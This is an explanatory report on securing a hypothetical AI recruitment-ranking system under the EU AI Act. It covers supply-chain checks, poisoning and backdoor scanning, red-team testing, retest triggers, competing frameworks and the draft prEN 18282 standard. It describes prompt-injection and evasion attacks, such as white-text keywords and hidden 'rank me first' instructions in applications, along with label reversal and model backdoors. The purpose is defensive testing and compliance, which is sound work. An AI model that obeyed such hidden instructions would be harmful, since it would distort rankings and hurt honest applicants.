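To update dependencies, a tool proposes new package versions, an isolated machine without production passwords installs and tests them, and a second engineer reviews the changes. The company can record the dependencies in a software bill of materials that follows the revised minimum standard from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026), the list must now include indirect dependencies at every depth, and its author should distinguish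 between information they lack and information they are withholding. The standard covers AI systems but has no fields specific to them, so the company would have to add the base model and datasets under separate guidance from CISA and the G7.

If a rejected package has already run on another machine, the platform engineer also has to replace that machine's credentials.

ETSI requires developers to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the company can't rely on the maker's published scores. It may use a poorly documented model only if it justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds safeguards. ETSI also tells developers to manage the risk from functions they don't need. If the company ranks only text, a model that also reads images gives attackers another way to attack without benefiting the company.

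"No backdoor trigger found" is the weakest pass condition in the table, because scanners miss many kinds of trigger. The security engineer should record which scanner ran and what it can detect, so that nobody later takes the result as proof that the model has no backdoor.

Before a training job starts, a script compares the hashes of the data, base model, code and lock file with the approved list. This takes minutes and prevents an engineer from training on a file that skipped an earlier check. A record links each set of weights to its inputs. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't track everything that shapes a model's weights, and advise them to document the gaps.

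During evaluation, the tester takes 500 applications that recruiters rejected and tries each of ten attack techniques on a different 50. One technique hides keywords in white text, and another adds an instruction to rank the applicant first. An attack succeeds if it moves the application into the top tenth for its vacancy.

The limit applies to each technique because a total can hide a serious weakness. Five successes in 500 attempts is only 1%, but if all five came from one technique tried 50 times, that technique worked 10% of the time. Applicants would soon share it online. The company may be able to fix the weakness without changing the model, for example by removing text invisible to human readers from applications before the model processes them. The tester then has to run the whole set again, because the change could affect honest applications too.

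*Release.* Two people approve the release, and a script confirms that the weights are the ones the tester evaluated. Booth and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. They also suggest being ready to continue without the model, which here means recruiters read the applications in the order they arrived. ETSI requires a tested recovery plan and requires the system's operator to tell users before updating the model.

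The company should also keep a list of the versions that are still safe to restore, because an older model may have a weakness that led the company to replace it.

*Retraining.* Every three months, the company adds recruiters' ratings of the system's rankings to its training data. These ratings go through data intake like any other batch, and ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback. A fixed limit on the number of ratings per account is safer than a percentage. With 20,000 ratings, a 1% limit would let one account supply 200, and a few hundred examples were enough to influence a model in the feedback experiment described earlier. An attacker can still open several accounts, so the data engineer should also look for accounts that rate in the same way.

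Comparing each version only with the one before it allows a slow decline. If the check allows each version to lose one percentage point of accuracy, four retrainings can lower it by four points without any version failing. The tester should also compare each new version with a fixed reference, such as the first version the company released.

### Every change, every night or before a release

| When | Checks | Time (illustrative) |
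|---|---|---|
| Every change | Hashes, lock file, search for passwords in the code, vulnerability scan, ordinary software tests, 20 known attacks | Under 10 minutes |
| Every night | 200 randomly chosen attacks, accuracy on 1,000 applications, new vulnerability reports for installed packages | 2 hours |
| Before a release | All attack techniques, adaptive attacks, human testers, rollback rehearsal | 1 week |

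The company scans for backdoors when it accepts a base model and again before it releases a fine-tuned version, because a backdoor could come from either the original weights or the fine-tuning data.

A team cannot afford to run every check on every change. Suppose the automated part of the release test takes 12 hours on eight rented processors at €3 an hour each, which comes to €288. If the team makes 20 changes a day, testing each one this way would cost €5,760 a day and keep ten groups of eight processors running around the clock. Most of those changes would be small corrections to the user interface or the documentation.

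The nightly test can catch large increases in the failure rate quickly but may miss small ones. Suppose the current version fails against 1% of the company's collected attacks, and the team sets an alarm to go off if six or more of a random 200 succeed. Chance alone would set it off about once every two months. If a change raised the failure rate to 5%, the alarm would go off on the first night about 94% of the time, and the team would have only one day's changes to search for the cause. A smaller increase, such as from 1% to 2%, could go unnoticed for many nights, so the team should also look at the total over several weeks.

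Vulnerability scans need to run at night even when nobody has changed the code, because researchers may report a flaw in a package the company installed months ago.

Booth and colleagues say that automated tools should ideally do the vast majority of the work of securing development. They suggest running security tests automatically as regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work, so that a person can then examine the results that exceed a threshold. Automated testing suits the checks in the first two rows of the table but not the search for new kinds of attack. The tester should also keep some attacks out of the nightly tests, or the team may gradually adjust the system to the attacks those tests contain.

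### What triggers a full retest?

A full retest means running the complete set of release tests again, even if the model passed them last month.

| Event | What the company repeats |
|---|---|
| New training data or retraining | Data intake, training and all release tests |
| New base model | Everything from model intake onwards |
| New tools or permissions | The threat model and all release tests |
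| Newly published attack | The new attack first, then all release tests if the system needs a repair |

A team can easily overlook a change of permissions, because the weights and their hash stay the same. Suppose the company lets the system e-mail rejections automatically. Before the change, an instruction hidden in an application could distort a ranking, but a recruiter would still see that ranking. After the change, the instruction might make the system reject other applicants before anyone has read their applications. The old tests didn't cover this outcome, because the system couldn't send e-mails at the time.

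The company can save time by testing a newly published attack separately first. If someone publishes a way to hide instructions in a PDF file, the security engineer might try it on 50 applications within two working days. If it never works, the team adds it to the nightly collection, although the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. If it works, returning to the previous version probably won't help, because that version is likely to have the same weakness. The company then needs a safeguard outside the model, or has to switch off the ranking until it has one.

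When a company uses a model through an online service, the supplier may change the model. ETSI recommends that developers offer previews and fixed version numbers so that customers can test a change before it affects them. The job-ranking company avoids this problem by keeping its own copy of the weights.

Published guidance differs on how much change justifies a retest. Booth and colleagues recommend one whenever a developer retrains a model or adds a data source, and the NCSC also recommends one after retraining. ETSI recommends new security tests only after "major" updates, a term it doesn't define, but it requires a review of threats whenever a setting changes. Neither Booth and colleagues nor ETSI name a newly published attack as a reason to retest, although both expect teams to keep up with new threats. The stricter rule is safer for a system that ranks people, since a small amount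 of new data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

### What do the main frameworks add?

All four documents in the table are voluntary unless a contract or another law requires a company to follow them. This includes ETSI's specification, even though it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Document | What it covers | What it adds to the gates |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues (2024) | Development, excluding deployment and operation | A suggested priority for each task, and criteria for rollback |
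| ETSI TS 104 223 (2025) | The whole lifecycle, including disposal | Named roles for each group of requirements |
| NCSC principles (UK) | The whole lifecycle | A formal security review before production |
| Australian guidance (October 2025) | The supply chain for data, models and software | Isolation of outside data, and a registry of approved models |

Booth and colleagues say their document is a starting point for each organisation to adapt, not a checklist. They rate verifying an acquired model as a high priority, and adding adversarial examples to the training and test data as a medium one. The ratings help a small team decide what to do first. But the document does not cover deployment and operation, which are also part of the job-ranking company's work.

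Their document has to be used together with NIST's general framework for secure software. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) published a draft revision of that framework, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, in December 2025. According to slides from NIST, the draft adds practices for improving security processes over time and for testing updates before delivery. NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but the project page for NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1 as final.

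ETSI's specification is clearer about who does what. The job-ranking company is a "developer", and a customer who installs the system is a "system operator". The operator must also test the system before using it, with the developer's support. The specification recommends independent security testers. The company's evaluation gate doesn't meet this recommendation if the tester reports to the same manager as the engineers. A small company could hire an outside tester for major releases and use its own staff for the rest.

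ETSI adopted the specification's successor, the European standard EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. It keeps the same 13 principles and refers to a separate document on how to assess whether a system conforms. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI (2026) announced it as a baseline for suppliers, integrators and operators. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the implementation guide works through cases such as a hospital chatbot and a fraud detection system, which may help a team that finds the principles too general.

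Only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, and not every European standard is harmonised. ETSI says EN 304 223 can support the Act's cybersecurity rules, but the standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no related directive or regulation, which suggests that it is not harmonised. The company can use the standard to organise its work but should not assume that following it is enough to comply with the Act.

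The frameworks overlap a great deal, partly because they share origins. ETSI built its standard on British documents, including the NCSC's guidelines. The frameworks' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if four groups had reached the same conclusions separately.

Booth and colleagues, like ETSI's specification, leave each organisation to decide how many successful attacks a model may allow before it fails, because the right number depends on the system. Booth and colleagues also recommend scanning every model for backdoors but don't specify how reliable the scan must be, so a company could run a poor scanner and still report that it had followed the recommendation.

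### What happens in practice?

Herpig reported a lack of suitable tools in 2020, but that finding is now mainly of historical interest. His figure came from a study of only 28 organisations, and many tools for signing and scanning models have come out since.

LiteLLM's team had relaxed its laptop rule before the October attack because the rule made frequent fixes harder. The job-ranking company could require each exception to have a named approver and an expiry date, after which the normal rule automatically applies again.

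False alarms, which are common with model scanners, are another obstacle. If a gate keeps blocking work for no reason, staff will look for a way around it. Checks with many false alarms can show a warning instead, while reliable ones, such as a hash comparison, block work automatically. Someone still has to read the warnings, so each check needs an owner with time set aside for it.

Booth and colleagues note that rebuilding a model can take considerable time and money. A company that has just spent six weeks on training will be reluctant to reject the result, which is a good reason to set the limits before training starts and let someone who is not responsible for the deadline decide.

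### Do the frameworks reduce incidents?

Booth and colleagues write that following the practices "should help" developers reduce the number of vulnerabilities and the harm they cause. This is reasonable, since several of the practices would have blocked known attacks. But neither their document nor ETSI's specification compares incident rates between organisations that follow it and those that don't. The chair of the responsible committee says in ETSI's announcement of the European standard that organisations can have "full confidence" in systems that are secure by design. ETSI's specification more cautiously says that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even after controls are in place.

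A convincing comparison of companies that follow a framework with those that don't would be difficult. Suppose 2% of companies have a serious incident each year and a framework cuts this to 1%. A study would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies that follow a framework also tend to keep better logs, so they may discover and report more incidents even if they suffer fewer. Large companies may be more likely both to adopt a framework and to attract attackers.

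A single company can test its own gates much more easily. Once a month, the security engineer could submit a harmless batch with reversed labels, a package with a wrong hash, or a model file in a forbidden format, without telling the gate's owner. These drills test only for faults the engineer thought of, so the company should also record how often staff bypass a gate and investigate every real fault that gets through.

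## What evidence can show that a system meets Article 15?

To show that a system meets Article 15, a provider needs a file that links each foreseeable attack to a safeguard, a test and a measured result, because no single test is enough. The provider also has to keep the file accurate while customers use the system. A harmonised standard could give the file more legal weight, but the one on AI cybersecurity was still a draft in late 2026. Until it is finished, each provider has to make its own case that its level of protection is "appropriate".

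### From the law to a file

The company that sells the job-ranking system would start with risk management. It would record that applicants may hide text to raise their ranking, estimate how likely and harmful this is, choose a safeguard, and set the limit its tests must meet. It would also record the remaining risk and who accepted it.

These records become part of the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires before the system goes on the market. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents. These parts matter most for security:

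- how the provider used pre-trained models and other companies' tools
- where the training data came from, and how people labelled and cleaned it
- the test procedures, metrics, logs and reports
- the cybersecurity measures
- the standards the provider applied or, if it applied none, a detailed description of what it did instead
- the plan for monitoring the system after sale

The person responsible must date and sign the test reports. The company should store each limit with the date it was set, to show that this happened before the test. Each report should also contain the hash of the tested weights, because without it nobody can confirm that the company tested the version it sold.

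Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The job-ranking company might tell customers that it tested only PDF files in English and German, and that one in 50 applications with white text reached the top tenth (invented figures). Customers need to know these limits but not the exact wording of the attacks, which the company can keep in the technical documentation.

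The next step is the conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Annex VI, a provider that does this alone verifies its quality management system, checks the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development and monitoring match what it documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and, for most Annex III systems, registers the system in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years.

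Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. The job-ranking company could count the applications that contain hidden text and ask customers to report strange rankings. The company must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, and correct or withdraw a system that no longer complies.

Retraining every three months doesn't necessarily require a new conformity assessment. A provider needs a new one after a "substantial modification", and the Act's definition excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment. The company should therefore describe its retraining in advance, with the limits that every new version must meet. Allowing the system to e-mail rejections automatically, which nobody had planned, could well count as a substantial modification.

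### When may a provider assess itself?

Article 43 lets most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as recruitment or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
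| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law names |

A notified body is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The job-ranking company doesn't need one, whether or not a standard exists. A company that sells facial recognition has to use one if there are no harmonised standards or common specifications for the Act's technical requirements.

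The 2026 amendments kept the existing assessment routes for products. If the law covering a product allows assessment without a third party, the manufacturer doesn't need one merely because the product contains high-risk AI (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). But under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, choosing self-assessment doesn't remove a product from the high-risk category (Mondaq, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*).

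Self-assessment is cheaper, but nobody outside the provider has to examine its evidence before the first sale. An authority can ask for the file later, and a provider that then supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover.

### What a harmonised standard adds

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains that a regulator then treats the product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. The regulator has to make the case against conformity, but the provider still has to prove that it followed the standard.

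The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. Its reference appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, which requires a quality management system, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes. A company could use an EN 18286 certificate to show that it has a procedure for testing its models, but not that the models resist attack.

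The standard intended for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, a draft ("pr") from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The May 2026 version arranges the work in steps, which the table applies to the job-ranking system using invented examples.

| Step in the draft | Example |
|---|---|
| Determine the circumstances | The system runs on customers' servers, and anyone can send an application |
| Identify AI-specific vulnerabilities | The model reads text that recruiters can't see |
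| Identify threats | An applicant hides keywords, or a customer's employee reverses labels |
| Judge the risks | Hidden keywords are likely and harm honest applicants |
| Choose measures | Remove invisible text and have recruiters check the ranking |
| Test | Try ten techniques on 50 applications each |
| Document | Save the reasons, limits and results |

The step for choosing measures is the longest. For each of the five attacks in Article 15(5), it has a separate clause for each of the five verbs (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control), which makes 25 combinations. A further clause covers threats to generative models. The provider feeds the results into its general risk management under Article 9, for which CEN and CENELEC are drafting a companion standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026).

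The CEN-CENELEC draft also clarifies some of the Act's unclear wording. It defines a "control" as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time, so having a recruiter check the ranking would count. The draft allows both technical and organisational measures, although paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. It defines a "model flaw" as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits. Configuration includes system prompts, so a carelessly written system prompt could be a model flaw.

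Some of the draft's definitions also differ from the Act's. The draft limits adversarial examples to inputs with a "small perturbation", whereas the Act covers any input designed to cause a mistake. A paragraph of white text may not count as a small perturbation, though it could still count as model evasion or prompt injection, which the draft defines separately. Providers should test for the Act's wider meaning, because the Act is what binds them.

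The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, such as patching servers and protecting passwords, so a company could follow every clause and still install malware through a package like LiteLLM. Since Article 15(5) covers system vulnerabilities in general, the company needs separate evidence of its ordinary security.

The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the provider can justify them in the technical documentation. This flexibility is necessary because no scanner can reliably find a backdoor triggered by a topic, but it also gives careless providers an excuse. A good justification would name the rejected technique, explain why it doesn't work for this system, and include a test of the alternative.

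### The testing clause

Clause 11 of the draft covers testing. Its headings include "life cycle triggers", presumably the events that require a new test, such as retraining. It also has separate headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, and tests that try to exploit the model or algorithm. The adversarial testing part covers the choice of attacks, the design of the test and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

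"Composite and red-team testing" comes next. A composite test probably combines attacks, for example by using hidden text in an application to activate a backdoor. Testing each attack separately could miss how they work together.

The testing clause ends with acceptance criteria. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. These are unlikely to be numerical limits for each kind of system, because the whole clause takes up only about three pages and the acceptance criteria share one page with two other kinds of test and the start of the next clause. So the job-ranking company will probably still have to defend its own limit of one success in 50.

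### Where the draft stands

CEN-CENELEC closed the public enquiry on prEN 18282 in mid-July 2026. The catalogue still lists the draft at the enquiry stage, with no vote result and a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. In October 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service's updated *AI Act* (2025) timeline listed only the quality management standard as published.

The first version of a delayed AI standard may contain defects that reviewers have already pointed out. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that they could save time by skipping the formal vote on such a standard after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This shortcut is optional, and they held a formal vote on the quality management standard.

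A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission cited the quality management standard ten weeks after its planned publication date of 4 August 2026. The same interval would put the citation of prEN 18282 in late March 2027, about eight months before Article 15 applies to recruitment systems. That estimate is optimistic, because the standards for high-risk systems missed their deadlines of April and August 2025.

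The legal date won't move if the standard is late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the legislators chose fixed dates and advises companies not to expect another extension. The job-ranking company can use the draft standard to organise its file now, but it should record which version it used and compare it with the final text.

### A file for the job-ranking system

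The table links each attack in Article 15(5) to a check, a result and a place in the documentation. All results are invented.

| Attack | Check | Result | Where it is documented | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Hash comparison and label audit | All hashes match, and recruiters disagree with 17 of 300 labels | Description of the training data, signed audit report | Good for changes after delivery, weak for a few false labels |
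| Model poisoning | Fixed revision, review of all scripts, backdoor scan | The commit hash matches, and the scanner finds no trigger | Description of pre-trained components, scan report | Good for the file's origin, weak for backdoors |
| Adversarial examples | Ten techniques on 50 applications each | One success with white text, none with the other nine | Signed test report, instructions for use | Moderate for these techniques, weak for new ones |
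| Confidentiality attacks | 1,000 attempts to extract past applicants' details, and a membership inference test | No details extracted, and an AUC of 0.55 | Signed test report, description of access controls | Moderate, because a better attack may succeed |
| Model flaws | Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the file type, in 200 applications | Three applications move more than ten places | Test report, list of known limits | Weak, because nobody has an agreed list of flaws |

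The single success with white text is within the company's limit, but the true success rate for this technique could be as high as about 9% (at 95% confidence). For each of the nine techniques without a success, it could be as high as almost 6%. The report should give these upper bounds next to the counts.

The label audit has a similar problem, because it would usually miss a batch in which someone had reversed 1% of the labels. Results from the second, targeted audit sample would strengthen the evidence in this row.

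The evidence on model poisoning is the weakest because backdoor scanners have limits, and more scans of the same kind would add little. The company can instead give evidence that a backdoor would do limited harm. For example, it could show that the software blocked every attempt by a test script to make the system reject an applicant or send an e-mail. It could also measure how often recruiters read applications that the system ranked low.

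Nothing in the table shows that the company can respond to an attack or resolve it, although Article 15(5) lists both. A dated record of a rollback rehearsal, in which staff restored an earlier version in 11 minutes, would be evidence that it can respond. To show that it can resolve data poisoning, the company could add harmless false records to a test dataset, then time how long staff take to find them, remove them and retrain the model.

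The table also leaves out ordinary security. The company would add its vulnerability scans, access logs and bills of materials to the same file and note that they fall outside prEN 18282.

### Certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

Under Article 42(2), a provider can also use a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, provided the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. The system is then presumed to meet only the requirements of Article 15 that the certificate or statement covers. A certificate confirming that the job-ranking system stores its keys safely and verifies its updates would support those two points, but it would not show whether the system resists reversed labels or white text.

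This limits the route's value for now. The first scheme, EUCC, uses general criteria for hardware and software products. It wasn't designed around attacks such as data poisoning, so a provider would still need most of the evidence in the table.

The other route is through the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 12 of that law sets three conditions for a high-risk system to count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements:

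1. The product meets the law's essential cybersecurity requirements, for example on access control and secure updates.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the law's requirements.
3. The declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

Because of the last condition, the manufacturer still needs test results on attacks such as poisoning. The route mainly saves the manufacturer from writing two separate files on the same security measures.

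Some providers also can't use it. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, including the hospital's X-ray model. The job-ranking system could qualify if customers install it as software, but might not if they only reach it through a website.

Standards for this route are also at an early stage. The first one appeared on 18 November 2026 and sets out general principles for many kinds of product, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More than 30 others are in preparation. The drafts that Help Net Security describes cover products such as password managers and connected toys, so they are unlikely to help with recruitment software.

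Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that, since 11 September 2026, the law has also required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The main product requirements follow in December 2027, the same month Article 15 starts to apply to recruitment systems. A company whose product falls under both laws should plan for the shorter reporting deadline.

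### Information from suppliers

Much of the evidence in the table depends on people outside the company. Only the maker of the base model knows what data the model was trained on and who could change its weights. The written agreement that Article 25 requires between a provider and its suppliers can provide some of this information. For a paid model, the job-ranking company could ask for the origin of the training data, the results of the supplier's own backdoor tests, and a warning within two days if someone tampers with the weights.

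Article 25 protects trade secrets, so a supplier may refuse to hand over its training data even under the agreement. The company could then ask for a summary, or ask the supplier to run an agreed test and sign the result.

Suppliers of free and open-source components, such as Python libraries, don't have to make such an agreement. The exception is reasonable because volunteers might stop publishing if every commercial user could demand documents from them.

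Article 25's exception for open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. The job-ranking company downloaded an open language model, so in principle it needs a written agreement with the model's developer. The Act doesn't explain how a developer would make such agreements with the thousands of people who download its model. Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, but it exempts most open models without systemic risk. In practice, the company may get only the licence and a public model card.

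An open model makes some evidence easier to gather because the company can scan the weights, keep an exact copy and test it without limits. A supplier that offers its model only through an online service may provide better documents, but customers can't inspect the weights. The better choice depends on which gap the company can fill with other evidence. If neither the documents nor its own tests can support an important claim, the company should choose a different model.

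### Is "appropriate" too vague to enforce?

Article 15 sets no numerical minimum, so one provider can call a 2% attack success rate appropriate and another can call 10% appropriate. A bigger problem is that the provider also chooses what kind of attacker to test against. As the tests on Mądry and colleagues' classifier showed, a model can score far better against an attacker who doesn't have its weights. A provider could therefore get a high score by assuming that nobody will obtain the weights, without improving the model.

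A common reply is that fixed limits would soon be outdated, and the history of image classifiers supports this. If a law had required 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the k-winners-take-all defence would have passed on its developers' figures, although better attacks later broke it. The same limit would be too low for today's best models. A limit chosen for small photographs also has no obvious meaning for a system that ranks job applications.

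This is a good argument against putting a number in the law, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice of attacker entirely to the provider. A standard could define the minimum attacker for each type of system without setting the limit. For recruitment, that might be an applicant who knows which product the employer uses and has practised on another copy of it. This description would stay relevant longer than a percentage because it depends on what applicants can do, not on the latest attack method.

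The Act already limits the choice to some extent. Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable risks, and Article 8 refers to the state of the art. A provider that built its system on a public model would struggle to defend the assumption that attackers can't see any of the weights. An authority reading the file could also check whether the testers knew how the defence worked and how many attempts they made. But when providers assess their own systems, the authority may not check until the system has ranked thousands of applicants.

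Until a court or an authority interprets "appropriate", the people who write the standards will strongly influence its meaning, and outsiders have found it hard to learn who they are. A complaint to the European Ombudsman described a request to the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the drafting committee. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed in November. Access to the texts is also a problem, since the German standards body sells the draft of prEN 18282 from €149.80. The Commission has proposed free access to standards developed under EU law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, but the Parliament and the Council still have to approve this.
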